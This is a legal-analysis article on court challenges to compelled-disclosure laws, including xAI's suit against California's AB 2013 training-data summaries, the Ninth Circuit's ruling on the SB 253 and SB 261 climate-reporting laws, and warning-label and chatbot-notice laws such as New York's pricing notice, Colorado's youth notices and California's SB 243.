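California also faces a problem over how useful the summaries are. It defends the law against the trade-secret claim by stressing how general they can be, but the more general they are, the less they tell a buyer. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on one of her drawings. The summary may name a source and a collection period that she can check, but the law does not expressly require a searchable list of works.

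Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology argue that the summaries would help parents learn whether a model's training data included known child abuse images. None of the twelve topics covers this, and parents could not find out from an answer such as "public internet data." The group's business examples are stronger, because a hospital that must protect patient records or a company worried about copyright claims could act on a yes or no about personal or copyrighted data.

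### Can a state make a company publish a trade secret?

xAI's complaint called AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. Publication destroys it. xAI says its datasets help set Grok apart, and that forced publication would therefore be an uncompensated taking.

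The leading case is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given federal regulators test data to register its pesticides, and Congress later allowed the government to disclose some of that data. The Supreme Court held that whether disclosure was a taking depended on what Monsanto could reasonably expect when it submitted the data. From 1972 to 1978, the law promised to keep data confidential if a company marked it as a trade secret, so disclosing data from those years could be a taking. Monsanto could not claim a taking for data it submitted before 1972, when it had no such promise, or after 1978, when it knew that disclosure was possible.

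AB 2013 fits awkwardly into this scheme because California never promised xAI confidentiality, and xAI never gave California its data in exchange for a license. Sokhansanj observes that the law covers models from before its enactment, which could strengthen a takings claim over xAI's older models. But when xAI gathered data after September 2024, it knew that a disclosure duty was coming.

xAI's most favorable precedent is *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). Massachusetts had required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand, and allowed the state to publish the lists for health reasons. The First Circuit, which covers much of New England, found an unconstitutional taking, even though tobacco was already a heavily regulated industry. One judge, Bruce Selya, would have treated forced disclosure of a trade secret as an automatic taking, much as courts treat the government's seizure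 of land. xAI wants courts to adopt that view.

The decision does not bind California courts, and Massachusetts had demanded much more detail than AB 2013 does. A brand's ingredient list comes close to a recipe, unlike a statement that a company trained on public web pages.

In *Stolfi*, the Ninth Circuit rejected the automatic rule for trade secrets. It weighed three factors from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the economic impact on the owner, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations and the character of the government's action. By xAI's account, the court reasoned that drug companies should expect disclosure rules because their industry is highly regulated. California applied this reasoning to xAI, telling Bernal that the company "should have expected that it would face increased regulatory scrutiny" even though generative AI is new. The argument is weaker for AI than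 for medicines because governments have regulated drug sales closely for generations, whereas xAI dates from 2023, when few laws were specific to generative AI.

Bernal did not have to resolve this, because xAI had not said what its secrets were. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes his view that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets and his criticism of the company's "generalized, abstract" pleading. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes a similar criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals." The claim failed "based on the Complaint as pled," so xAI could still return with specifics. Courts let companies file such details under seal, so a company can prove it has a trade secret without making it public.

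The summaries that other developers have posted make that harder. Sokhansanj argues that if the attorney general accepts OpenAI's and Anthropic's general descriptions, xAI would have to show why its own summary would reveal more than theirs. According to Popular AI, xAI argues in its reply brief on appeal that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what data to collect.

Even a successful takings claim might not block the law. The Constitution allows takings if the government pays, and the *Monsanto* Court set aside an injunction because the company could seek compensation. But courts have differed on this, and the tobacco companies did get an order blocking the Massachusetts law.

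### The vagueness claim

xAI also argued that it could not tell what the law required, because AB 2013 does not define "dataset" or "data point" and says its list of topics is not exhaustive. Bernal noted that xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint without difficulty. He conceded that "high-level summary" is not a model of clarity, but a precise list of topics follows it. The Ninth Circuit has upheld laws with no list of factors at all, so a partial list was likely enough.

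Two of xAI's questions remain open. The law refers in some places to data for "training" and in others to data for "development," and Bernal wanted evidence about how the industry uses those words. He declined to decide whether the law covers systems that a company licenses from someone else, because xAI had brought an as-applied challenge and had not alleged that it had any such systems.

### The appeal

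In its opening brief in May 2026, xAI called Bernal's decision "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). The company mainly argues that commercial speech means only speech that proposes a transaction. It cites *United States v. United Foods* (2001), but the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology points out that xAI quotes the case incompletely, since the Supreme Court wrote that commercial speech is "usually defined" that way. xAI also argues that it has no economic motive to publish the summaries. The nonprofit replies that drug companies have no economic motive to list side effects either.

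California answered in July that information to help consumers compare AI models is "classic commercial speech" (MLex, *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court*, 2026). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organization at Columbia University, argued for a relaxed test whenever a law promotes accurate information about commercial products (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026). Its support matters because free-speech groups often side with the company in compelled-speech cases, as EFF did with X. A group of AI researchers and policy organizations warned that undisclosed data can hide personal information, illegal material and benchmark contamination, in which test questions leak into the training data and inflate a model's scores (MLex, *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law*, 2026).

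Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the case on November 18, 2026. Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends, Popular AI reports. xAI had raised the same concern with the Supreme Court, listing things consumers might like to know, including how Hermès sets its prices, whether Whole Foods sources its groceries sustainably and how many hours junior bankers work at Goldman Sachs.

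California could answer that AB 2013 concerns what went into a product, while the bankers' hours do not. That wouldn't distinguish the Whole Foods example, because a grocer's suppliers look similar to an AI developer's data sources. A better limit may come from *Central Hudson*, which requires a state to show that the information serves an interest beyond curiosity. But relying on *Central Hudson* would mean giving up some of the lenient treatment California wants.

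As of November 28, the court had not published a decision. Bernal has paused the case in his own court until it does, and the disclosure duty remains in force.

### What each ruling would mean for other laws

| If the Ninth Circuit decides that... | Effect on AB 2013 | Effect on other disclosure laws |
|---|---|---|
| The summaries are commercial speech and *Zauderer* applies | It stays in force, and xAI's speech claim becomes very hard to win | States could defend most factual disclosures about AI products without extensive evidence |
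| They are commercial speech, *Central Hudson* applies and xAI is unlikely to win | It stays in force while Bernal examines the evidence | States would need proof that each disclosure is useful, and companies would have more reason to sue |
| They are commercial speech, but California probably asked for too much | California cannot enforce it against xAI for now | Legislatures could respond with shorter lists |
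| They are not commercial speech | It faces strict scrutiny and probably fails | Most duties to publish information about AI would be vulnerable |
| The law probably takes trade secrets or is too vague | California cannot enforce it against xAI for now | Laws with clearer terms and protection for secrets would be largely unaffected |

Supporters of AI regulation worry most about the fourth result. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* warns that a broad ruling could undermine the public reporting duties in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It considers the trade-secret and vagueness claims a smaller threat to those laws. One reason, according to Sokhansanj, is that SB 53 expressly lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish.

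A broad win for xAI is unlikely at this stage. A three-judge panel generally cannot overrule an earlier published decision of the same court, so these judges would have to distinguish this case from *Stolfi*. The climate ruling, issued nine days before the argument, makes that harder, because if a company's emissions figures are commercial speech, facts about a product's contents should be too. Two advocates on California's side told Transformer that they expect xAI to lose, though they have an interest in sounding confident.

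The judges could also divide the law, as the court did with the climate rules. They might leave the factual topics in force and block the two about purposes, on the theory that a company's reasons are closer to opinion. *Stolfi* makes even that difficult, since it upheld a duty to explain pricing decisions. Or they might rule only that Bernal did not abuse his discretion on a thin record, which would keep the summaries online but give other states little guidance.

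A ruling for California would protect laws that require disclosure of facts about a product, but not necessarily a duty to predict how dangerous a model might become. If xAI won an injunction, California could still enforce the law against other developers until they brought their own cases, because xAI challenges it only as it applies to xAI.

The Supreme Court could change the outcome whatever the Ninth Circuit does. PhRMA's petition in the Oregon case was still pending in September 2026, according to Georgetown Law's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. The justices ask for the federal government's view in only about a dozen cases a term, Morgan notes, so their request in June suggests real interest. If they took the case and confined commercial speech to sales proposals, Bernal's ruling would lose its main support. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology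 argue that AB 2013 could survive on older Ninth Circuit decisions such as *CTIA*, but a Supreme Court opinion defining commercial speech that narrowly would probably undermine those decisions too.

Justice Brett Kavanaugh addressed the underlying question as an appeals judge in 2014. He warned that if consumers' interest in information were enough to justify a disclosure requirement, states could make manufacturers disclose almost anything. He still voted to uphold the country-of-origin meat labels at issue, largely because such labels had a long history, whereas training-data summaries have almost none.

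## Emissions figures and risk forecasts: the Ninth Circuit's climate-disclosure ruling

A training-data summary describes choices a developer has already made, but laws on catastrophic risk also require companies to say what might go wrong later. The closest appellate guidance on that duty comes from a climate case, *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which another Ninth Circuit panel decided on November 9, 2026, nine days before the xAI argument. The panel let California collect figures on companies' own emissions but found that the state probably cannot require figures on other businesses' emissions or reports on the financial risks of climate change.

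The appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, so the judges decided only who was likely to win. Neither law has gone to trial.

### What SB 253 and SB 261 require

Governor Newsom signed both laws in October 2023. SB 253 applies to US companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in California, whether or not the public can buy their shares. The opinion estimates that it covers about 1,971 companies, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Each must report its greenhouse-gas emissions every year in three categories:

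- **Scope 1** covers sources that the company owns or controls, such as its boilers and delivery trucks.
- **Scope 2** covers the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that it buys.
- **Scope 3** covers other indirect emissions, both from suppliers and from customers. A carmaker's Scope 3 figure includes the exhaust from the cars it has sold.

The first Scope 1 and 2 reports were due on November 10, 2026, the day after the ruling. Scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027.

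SB 261 has a lower threshold, $500 million in annual revenue, and covers about 2,675 companies. Every two years, each must publish a report on its "climate-related financial risk". The statute defines this as a material risk of harm to the company's finances from physical risks, such as a flood at a warehouse, and from transition risks, such as a new carbon tax. Companies must follow either an equivalent standard or the 2017 recommendations of the Task Force on Climate-related Financial Disclosures, an industry-led international group. One recommendation is that a company describe how well its strategy would hold up under different amounts of warming. The report must also describe the measures the company has adopted to reduce and adapt to these risks.

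### How the case reached the appeals court

In 2024 the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest farm lobby and several Californian trade associations sued. Judge Otis Wright dismissed their claims that federal law displaced the two statutes and that California was regulating beyond its borders, which left the speech claim. In August 2025 he refused to block either law. He applied the lenient *Zauderer* test to SB 253, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *California Wins Key Victory in Ongoing Challenge to Its Climate Disclosure Laws*.

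The business groups asked the Ninth Circuit for an injunction while they appealed. They said the laws would make companies voice "the State's preferred views on climate change" (quoted in Climate Litigation Database, *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez*). In November 2025 they also filed an emergency application with Justice Elena Kagan. Eight days later, in an order that gave no reasons, the Ninth Circuit (2025) put SB 261 on hold and left SB 253 in force. The groups then withdrew the application (U.S. Supreme Court, *No. 25A561*, 2025).

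### Why a company's own emissions are commercial speech

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the majority opinion. Judge Mark Bennett agreed with part of the result and dissented from the rest.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Opening Brief* (2025) argued that the laws do not regulate commercial speech, and that the SB 253 figures do not concern a product or service on offer. The majority treated investment in a company as the relevant transaction. In a passage that WilmerHale quotes, it reasoned that emissions disclosures "function like product warnings in capital markets", because high emissions may signal a greater risk of poor returns.

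The majority also distinguished recent cases in which judges had applied strict scrutiny, reasoning that a company reporting its tons of carbon dioxide does not have to accept blame for them, attach moral meaning to them or endorse California's climate policy. An AI law that requires companies to report figures should avoid those three demands too.

This is a broader view of commercial speech than California needs against xAI. A training-data summary describes the product itself, while a company's emissions total provides little information about the quality of its products.

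### Why Scope 3 and the risk reports are different

The majority treated Scope 3 figures as noncommercial speech, and so applied strict scrutiny, because the figures describe what other people do. It called their subject "diffuse third-party conduct in the value chain" and found it too loosely connected to the reporting company's operations and its dealings with investors.

The quality of the data also counted against California. Morrison Foerster explains that a company would have to collect emissions figures from suppliers and contractors or estimate them from industry averages. The judges thought neither method was accurate enough to justify a mandate when the state had less burdensome options.

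That reasoning fits a supermarket with thousands of suppliers better than a carmaker. The exhaust from a carmaker's products is a fair measure of how much of its business is at risk if governments restrict petrol cars, so an investor might reasonably care more about it than about emissions from heating the factories. The majority nonetheless held that the link between Scope 3 emissions and investment decisions was too weak.

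SB 261 requires companies to report on their own business, but it failed because those reports must include predictions about uncertain events, including future legislation, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, and a view on how climate change should affect the company's business model and plans. The majority called these "subjective ideological assessments" on a politically contested subject, which companies had to make within a framework the state had chosen.

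The U.C. Berkeley Center for Consumer Law & Economic Justice's *Brief of Amicus Curiae*, filed in support of California before the ruling, had argued that the risk reports serve transparent markets and do not make a company give an opinion on climate change. This argument has considerable merit, since a company can say that rising seas threaten one of its warehouses without taking a position on climate policy, and a company that sees little risk can say so. The statute also gave companies some flexibility by accepting reports prepared under equivalent rules elsewhere. But the task force's recommendations go beyond listing hazards. A company that explains how its strategy would cope if the world sharply limited warming has to imagine the policies that would achieve this, which makes it difficult to keep opinion out of the answer.

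### What California had to prove

California gave the same two main reasons for all the disclosures, to inform investors and to reduce emissions. How those reasons fared depended on the disclosure:

| | Scopes 1 and 2 | Scope 3 | SB 261 risk reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
| Informing investors | A substantial interest, which the figures directly advance | Data too inaccurate, and too remote from investors' decisions | The state could encourage voluntary disclosure instead |
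| Reducing emissions | A substantial interest, with studies to support it | No relevant evidence of any reduction | No proof of any reduction, and the state could regulate emissions directly |
| Result | Reporting goes ahead | Likely unconstitutional | Likely unconstitutional |

The majority credited studies linking Scope 1 and 2 reporting to lower emissions. California had no comparable evidence for Scope 3, and the judges did not accept those studies as support for it. A state that wants to defend several AI reporting duties would be wise to gather evidence for each one.

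The business groups also argued in their brief that California had previously disclaimed any aim of reducing emissions. The disclaimer would have made sense earlier in the case, when the groups were claiming that the federal Clean Air Act preempted the laws, since a pure reporting law is easier to defend against that claim than a pollution rule. The majority still accepted emissions reduction as a substantial interest. States face the same temptation to describe an AI law as only a transparency measure when defending it against a preemption claim, and as a safety measure when defending it against a free speech claim.

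The majority rejected a third interest, preventing misleading speech, for lack of evidence. California pointed to companies that advertised their environmental credentials while lobbying against climate legislation. The majority found that such conduct is not inherently misleading, and that the record did not show that companies routinely mislead people when they talk about climate change. Under the narrow view of *Zauderer*, this finding would have ruled out lenient review, but the majority upheld the requirement to disclose emissions figures without relying on that test.

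The business groups argued that California could produce its own emissions estimates, and the majority's response depended on the level of scrutiny. It rejected the argument for Scopes 1 and 2 because intermediate scrutiny requires only a reasonable fit between the rule and its purpose. For Scope 3, it applied strict scrutiny and accepted state-generated estimates as a less restrictive alternative. A state can nearly always encourage voluntary disclosure or do the research itself, so a reporting law subject to strict scrutiny is likely to be struck down, however good its purpose.

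### How firm is the line between facts and forecasts?

Scope 3 figures describe emissions from a past year, but they failed because those emissions come from others in a company's value chain, such as its suppliers and customers. The ruling is therefore not simply a matter of facts passing and forecasts failing.

Scope 2 also fits awkwardly. When a company buys electricity, the emissions come from a power plant that usually belongs to someone else. The company estimates them by multiplying its metered use by an emissions rate, often an average for the regional grid. The majority still treated that estimate as information about the company's own operations. Even Scope 1 figures usually come from fuel records and standard conversion rates, since few companies measure their exhaust directly. The distinction is therefore a matter of degree, and depends on how directly the company controls the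 activity and how much estimation separates its records from the published number.

AI disclosures would fall along the same range. A count of security breaches at a developer's own offices resembles Scope 1. A report on what thousands of customers have built with its model looks more like Scope 3, at least where the developer cannot see what they are doing. An estimate of the chance that a future model helps someone build a weapon is close to the climate-risk reports SB 261 requires. The frontier safety laws require both reports on past events and risk assessments like this one.

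SB 261 also required companies to describe the measures they had adopted. Such a description reports existing practice, much like the existing moderation policies that Judge Cronan called factual in the New York case. The majority nonetheless found all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional, plausibly because the measures had to respond to the risks disclosed in the report, so a company could not describe them without first making the contested assessment. AI laws also often pair a risk assessment with an account of safeguards. A legislature could protect the safeguards requirement by making it apply whether or not a developer has published an assessment.

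### The problem of securities law

Public companies have long published forecasts of the kind that SB 261 requires. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, requires them to discuss the main factors that make their shares risky and to describe known trends and uncertainties that managers think are reasonably likely to affect results. In 2010 the SEC advised companies that these rules could cover climate change, including the effects of new legislation, physical damage and harm to reputation. In 2023 it adopted a rule requiring companies to say whether cybersecurity threats are reasonably likely to affect them materially.

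If a prediction about an uncertain future is noncommercial speech, these rules would seem to face strict scrutiny too. Morrison Foerster's account of the opinion mentions no holding on securities law, so any distinction has to come from the majority's reasoning.

The most natural transaction to link to a risk warning is the sale of shares. A company that sells stock to the public is making an offer, and a warning about risk is part of that offer. The Supreme Court remarked in *Ohralik v. Ohio State Bar* (1978) that the government regulates exchanges of information about securities without offending the First Amendment. SB 261 also applies to private companies that have never offered shares to the public. This difference helps distinguish SB 261 from securities regulation, but the majority weakened the distinction when it upheld the emissions figures and rejected the argument that California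 should have limited that law to public companies. Private companies also borrow money and look for investors.

Materiality does not separate the two either. Securities law generally limits risk disclosures to matters a reasonable investor would think important, and SB 261's definition likewise covered only "material" risks to a company's finances. On its face, SB 261 was more closely tied to investors' concerns than SB 253, which requires companies to report their emissions whether or not they affect returns.

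A better distinction is the choice of subject. Under the SEC's general rules, managers decide which risks are serious enough to discuss, so one company may write about interest rates and another about a patent dispute. California required every large company to address climate change, a subject on which the country is politically divided. The SEC's cybersecurity rule also picks a subject, but few people have a political objection to calling hackers a threat.

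Other courts have not exempted securities rules from First Amendment review. In *National Association of Manufacturers v. SEC* (2015), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., considered a rule on minerals from central African war zones. It found that the SEC could not make companies state that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", in part because the phrase implied moral responsibility for the war. The *Sanchez* majority reasoned similarly when it observed that emissions figures do not assign blame. In 2023, however, the Fifth Circuit applied *Zauderer* to an SEC rule that made companies explain why they were buying back their own shares, and those reasons are at least as subjective as a company's view of a flood risk. The court still found fault with the rule on administrative grounds.

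In 2024 the SEC adopted its own climate-disclosure rule, which would have required public companies to describe material climate risks. Lawsuits by states and business groups might have provided a direct test, but the agency stopped defending the rule in 2025, before any court had ruled on its merits.

So the fact that SB 261 required predictions probably cannot explain the result by itself, unless the Ninth Circuit is also ready to doubt much of ordinary securities regulation. The safer reading is that the result depended on several features together: the reports were predictive, they involved value judgments, their subject was politically contested, and they were only loosely connected to any particular sale. A state defending an AI risk report requirement would want to avoid as many of these features as it could. For example, it might require the report only from developers that sell access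 to the model in question, and let each company decide which hazards are material. Avoiding a contested subject would be harder, since people disagree sharply about how likely an AI catastrophe is.

### What remains undecided

The case now returns to Judge Wright, who must first decide whether SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. California courts ask whether the invalid part is separate in its wording and its operation, and whether the legislature would have adopted the rest without it. The first two points favor the state, because Scope 3 reporting has its own start date and, for the first few years, the law penalizes companies over those reports only if they fail to file them. The business groups could reply that Scope 3 is the largest share of many companies' emissions, so legislators may have seen it as the main purpose of the law. The rest of the law still seems more likely than not to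 survive, because Scope 1 and 2 reporting works by itself and was due to begin before any Scope 3 duty applied.

If Wright disagrees, the injunction would probably cover all of SB 253. Either side can also reargue the speech claim with a fuller record. California could look for evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, and the business groups could challenge the studies on Scopes 1 and 2.

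WilmerHale thinks the divided vote makes further review more likely. The parties had until about November 23 to ask a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. The Dispute Index's timeline, updated that day, lists nothing after the ruling. A petition to the Supreme Court would be due in early February 2027, or later if a party seeks rehearing.

The drug-price case, *PhRMA v. Stolfi*, could also undermine the part of the ruling that California won. If the Supreme Court hears it and limits commercial speech to proposals for a sale, emissions figures would be among the first disclosures to face strict scrutiny, because they are further from a sale than drug prices or training data. The part California lost, on SB 261 and Scope 3, would not change because those rules already face strict scrutiny.

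## Short notices and warnings to users

Many AI rules require much less than a climate report. A company that runs a chatbot may only have to tell users in one sentence that they are talking to a machine. Courts have still disagreed about such short notices. In October 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed a challenge to a one-line notice about algorithmic pricing. A month later a judge in Colorado blocked notices about social media and children's health.

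### New York's pricing notice

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in May 2025, covers businesses that use an algorithm and a consumer's personal data to set that consumer's price. The business must display "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" next to the price, in any font and format that is easy to see. The law exempts insurers and some financial firms. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and she must first give the business time to comply. After that, a court can impose a penalty of up to $1,000 per violation.

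The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued in July 2025, and Judge Jed Rakoff dismissed the case on October 8. The federation's *NRF v. James Appellants brief and special appendix* (2026) reprints his opinion. He applied the lenient *Zauderer* test, taking the broad view that it covers more than misleading advertisements.

The retailers conceded that they use such algorithms. The law applies only when a business has set a price this way, so Rakoff found the sentence necessarily accurate. The federation replied that even a true sentence could mislead, because shoppers might infer that the pricing was dangerous or involved invasive surveillance. Rakoff called this speculation, since the federation objected to an overall impression without showing that any particular word was misleading.

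The federation also argued that algorithms and artificial intelligence are controversial subjects. Rakoff pointed out that the Second Circuit had recently applied *Zauderer* to a notice about employees' reproductive-health rights, and that algorithms are no more controversial than abortion. He wrote that even if people disagree about the practice, a retailer's use of it is a fact. Judge Cronan relied on similar reasoning in the New York content-moderation case ten months later.

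New York did not need studies to defend the notice, because the Second Circuit does not require empirical evidence for a commercial disclosure. Rakoff thought it obvious that shoppers would not otherwise know how a retailer had set the price. He also did not think that one sentence on a web page would crowd out the retailers' own messages.

Rakoff dismissed the case with prejudice, so the federation cannot file an improved complaint unless an appeals court lets it. On appeal, the federation says it could produce consumer surveys. Its best argument concerns the term "personal data", which the statute defines as any data that someone could reasonably link to a specific consumer or device. Under that definition, a loyalty discount might carry the same notice as a price based on someone's browsing history, but many people associate the term with confidential information. Rakoff said the federation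 had not alleged that the statutory meaning conflicted with the ordinary one, so a new complaint could strengthen the claim.

The New York Attorney General defended the ruling in *Brief for Appellee* (2026), and EPIC filed a brief supporting the state. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which supports the retailers, lists the appeal as pending.

Two other 2026 rulings from New York courts help show the limits of Rakoff's decision. In August the Second Circuit found that a New York City law requiring delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' names and contact details was unconstitutional. According to Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps' data unconstitutional* (2026), the law required the companies to disclose information about customers as well as about their own services. In September Judge Valerie Caproni preliminarily blocked a state ban on using certain software's recommendations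 to set rents. *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test* (Devlin, 2026) explains that she treated the recommendations as commercial speech even though software generates them, and found that the ban probably failed intermediate scrutiny, though she called it a "close call". It is apparently easier for a state to require a business to disclose an algorithm than to restrict what the algorithm recommends.

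### Colorado's social-media notices

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring social media platforms with more than 100,000 active users in the state to inform users under eighteen about the effects of social media on "the developing brain" and on their health. The information had to come from peer-reviewed research or from a collection that the state was compiling. A platform could either design its own method, following standards the state had yet to publish, or show a pop-up when a user had spent an hour on the platform in a day or was using it between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. The pop-up had to repeat at least every thirty minutes. Penalties could reach $20,000 per violation, and each affected user counted as a separate violation.

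Judge William Martínez blocked the requirement on November 6, 2025, before it took effect. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), he found that the notices were probably not commercial speech, because they were not advertisements, they concerned social media in general rather than a particular product, and platforms had no economic reason to publish them. He therefore applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that Colorado had a compelling interest in informing young people, but found that the state could have encouraged voluntary notices or educated children itself. The state had already set up its own collection of research, which made the second option more plausible.

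Colorado argued that its law was flexible because platforms could write the notices themselves. Martínez thought this made no difference, since every platform still had to convey the state's view that heavy use may be risky. Because the law raised the same problem for every platform, he could also skip most of the analysis that *Moody* requires in a facial challenge, which helped NetChoice, the plaintiff. A chatbot law that requires the same notice from every operator would be open to the same kind of challenge.

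The weakest part of the opinion is its reliance on economic motive. Almost no company has a financial reason to warn customers about its own product, so if that factor mattered much, few safety warnings would count as commercial speech. The finding that the notices did not refer to a product is also doubtful, because they would have appeared on the platform the child was using. The Second Circuit has been more open to the idea that information about a free service can be commercial. In the hateful-conduct case, it accepted that a disclosure may help people decide where to spend their screen time.

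Colorado appealed, arguing that the law required "factual, research-based information" about the companies' own products, according to MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings* (2026). Utah, 42 other states and the District of Columbia supported it. The Center for Democracy & Technology and other digital-rights groups sided with NetChoice in a brief that called the message "neither factual nor uncontroversial," according to MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026). The Washington Legal Foundation, which also opposed the law, reports in *NetChoice v. Weiser* (2026) that Colorado dropped its appeal on December 2, 2026, so the preliminary injunction stands and the Tenth Circuit will not review Martínez's reasoning in that appeal.

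NetChoice has used the order against similar laws elsewhere. Its complaint against Minnesota calls the Colorado requirement "materially similar" (NetChoice, 2026). Minnesota's law was on hold by July 1, 2026 (Hoggard, 2026, *Minnesota social media warning label law blocked*). The state has asked the judge to dismiss the case, and its *Defendants' Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026) compares the platforms to tobacco companies that denied the risks of smoking for decades. NetChoice has since challenged California's warning law, AB 56 (Bilyk, 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*). Foster (2026) announced a fourth suit, against New York, on November 13 in *NetChoice Sues New York*. The New York case may be the most informative, because courts there must follow the Second Circuit's more generous reading of *Zauderer*.

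### Warnings about disputed science

A required warning can fail in court even if the court treats it as commercial speech. Texas required pornographic websites to display health warnings stating, among other things, that pornography weakens brain function and increases demand for prostitution. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2024), the Fifth Circuit treated the warnings as commercial speech but found them too contested to qualify for the *Zauderer* test. It also found them likely to fail intermediate scrutiny, so it kept them blocked. The Supreme Court later upheld the same law's age checks without reviewing the warnings.

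California's Proposition 65 requires warnings about chemicals "known to the state" to cause cancer. The state listed glyphosate after the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic. The US Environmental Protection Agency and other regulators disagreed. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit upheld a permanent injunction against the glyphosate warning. The court found "known" misleading because the statute gives the word a technical meaning that ordinary shoppers would not recognize. It also rejected a longer version, proposed by California, that described the disagreement.

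The acrylamide dispute was similar. The evidence that the chemical causes cancer comes mainly from animal studies. In 2022, the Ninth Circuit upheld a preliminary injunction against new lawsuits to enforce the warning on food, and a trial judge made the injunction permanent in 2025.

Science was also in dispute in *CTIA v. City of Berkeley* (2019), but the city won. Berkeley required phone retailers to tell customers that the federal government sets limits on radiation exposure, that carrying a switched-on phone in a pocket or bra may exceed them, and that the manual explains safe use. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, said the notice falsely implied that phones were dangerous. The Ninth Circuit read the sentences one by one, found each literally true, and refused to block the notice. Berkeley had described a federal guideline and taken no position on whether radiation below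 or above it causes illness. In 2020, however, the trial judge ruled that federal law displaced the notice, after the Federal Communications Commission objected that it overstated the risk.

A required warning can fail in court even when it describes a regulator's position. In 2025 Texas required foods with certain ingredients to carry a warning that foreign authorities do not recommend those ingredients. Companies argued that the warnings were misleading because the US Food and Drug Administration considers the ingredients safe, and a federal judge preliminarily blocked the law, according to FDA Law Blog's *Federal Court Preliminarily Enjoins Texas Labeling Law* (2026).

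### What separates the two groups

| Required statement | Form | Was the message disputed? | Unwelcome to the seller? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York pricing notice | One sentence beside the price | The practice was debated, but its use was not | Yes | Challenge dismissed; appeal pending |
| Berkeley phone notice | Three sentences at the point of sale | The court found each sentence true | Yes | Not blocked on speech grounds; later preempted |
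| Colorado youth notices | Health information, possibly in repeated pop-ups | Yes | Yes | Preliminarily blocked; appeal dropped |
| Texas adult-site warnings | Several warnings on each site | Yes | Yes | Preliminarily blocked |
| Glyphosate warning | Short label | Yes | Yes | Permanently blocked |
| Acrylamide warning | Short label | Yes | Yes | Permanently blocked |

A notice's length alone explains little about whether it survives in court. The Berkeley notice was much longer than the cancer warnings but did better. Size and frequency matter more, because *Zauderer* forbids undue burdens. In the San Francisco drinks case, the Ninth Circuit objected to a warning that filled 20% of an advertisement. But Rakoff cited a 2024 Fifth Circuit decision that accepted cigarette warnings covering 20% of advertisements and half of each pack. The message probably explains the difference, since hardly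 anyone now disputes that smoking kills.

Whether a notice makes a company speak against its own product does not explain which notices survive either. Retailers told Rakoff they feared the pricing notice would put customers off, and he upheld it anyway. Cigarette warnings are far more damaging to the seller. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges may still distrust such disclosures in close cases. That distrust seems to have influenced Martínez, who treated the platforms' lack of any incentive to discourage their users as evidence that the speech was not commercial.

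The notices that survived differ most clearly from those that were blocked in whether the required words assert something that informed people dispute. The surviving notices had the company report its own practice or an existing government standard, while the blocked ones made it endorse a conclusion about cause and effect, usually that using the product leads to illness. In blocking them, Martínez held that the speech wasn't commercial at all, while the Fifth and Ninth Circuits accepted that the warnings were commercial but found them too contested for lenient review.

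This makes it hard for a state to warn people about a new hazard before the evidence is settled, which is when warnings are most useful. Colorado's rule that notices must rest on peer-reviewed research did not solve this problem, because researchers can publish sound studies and still disagree about what they show.

### Telling users that they are talking to an AI

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, meaning AI systems that hold humanlike conversations and can sustain a relationship with a user. It excludes tools such as customer-service bots. Its main duties are to:

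- tell users that the chatbot is an AI, if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking it was human;
- tell users the operator knows to be minors that they are talking to an AI, and remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- disclose that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors;
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which must include referring users at risk to a crisis service;
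- report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention from July 2027, including the number of crisis referrals.

The first duty should be the easiest to defend. Like New York's pricing notice, it applies only when the statement is true, and nobody disputes that a chatbot is a machine. It also satisfies judges who think *Zauderer* covers only deception, because it arises only when someone could be deceived. A company could argue that a user who has chosen to talk to a fictional character does not want interruptions, and that the notice spoils an expressive work. That argument is stronger against repeated reminders than against a single notice, but one reminder every three hours is a much lighter burden than Colorado's thirty-minute pop-ups. Labels on political deepfakes raise a harder question because they attach to a speaker's political message.

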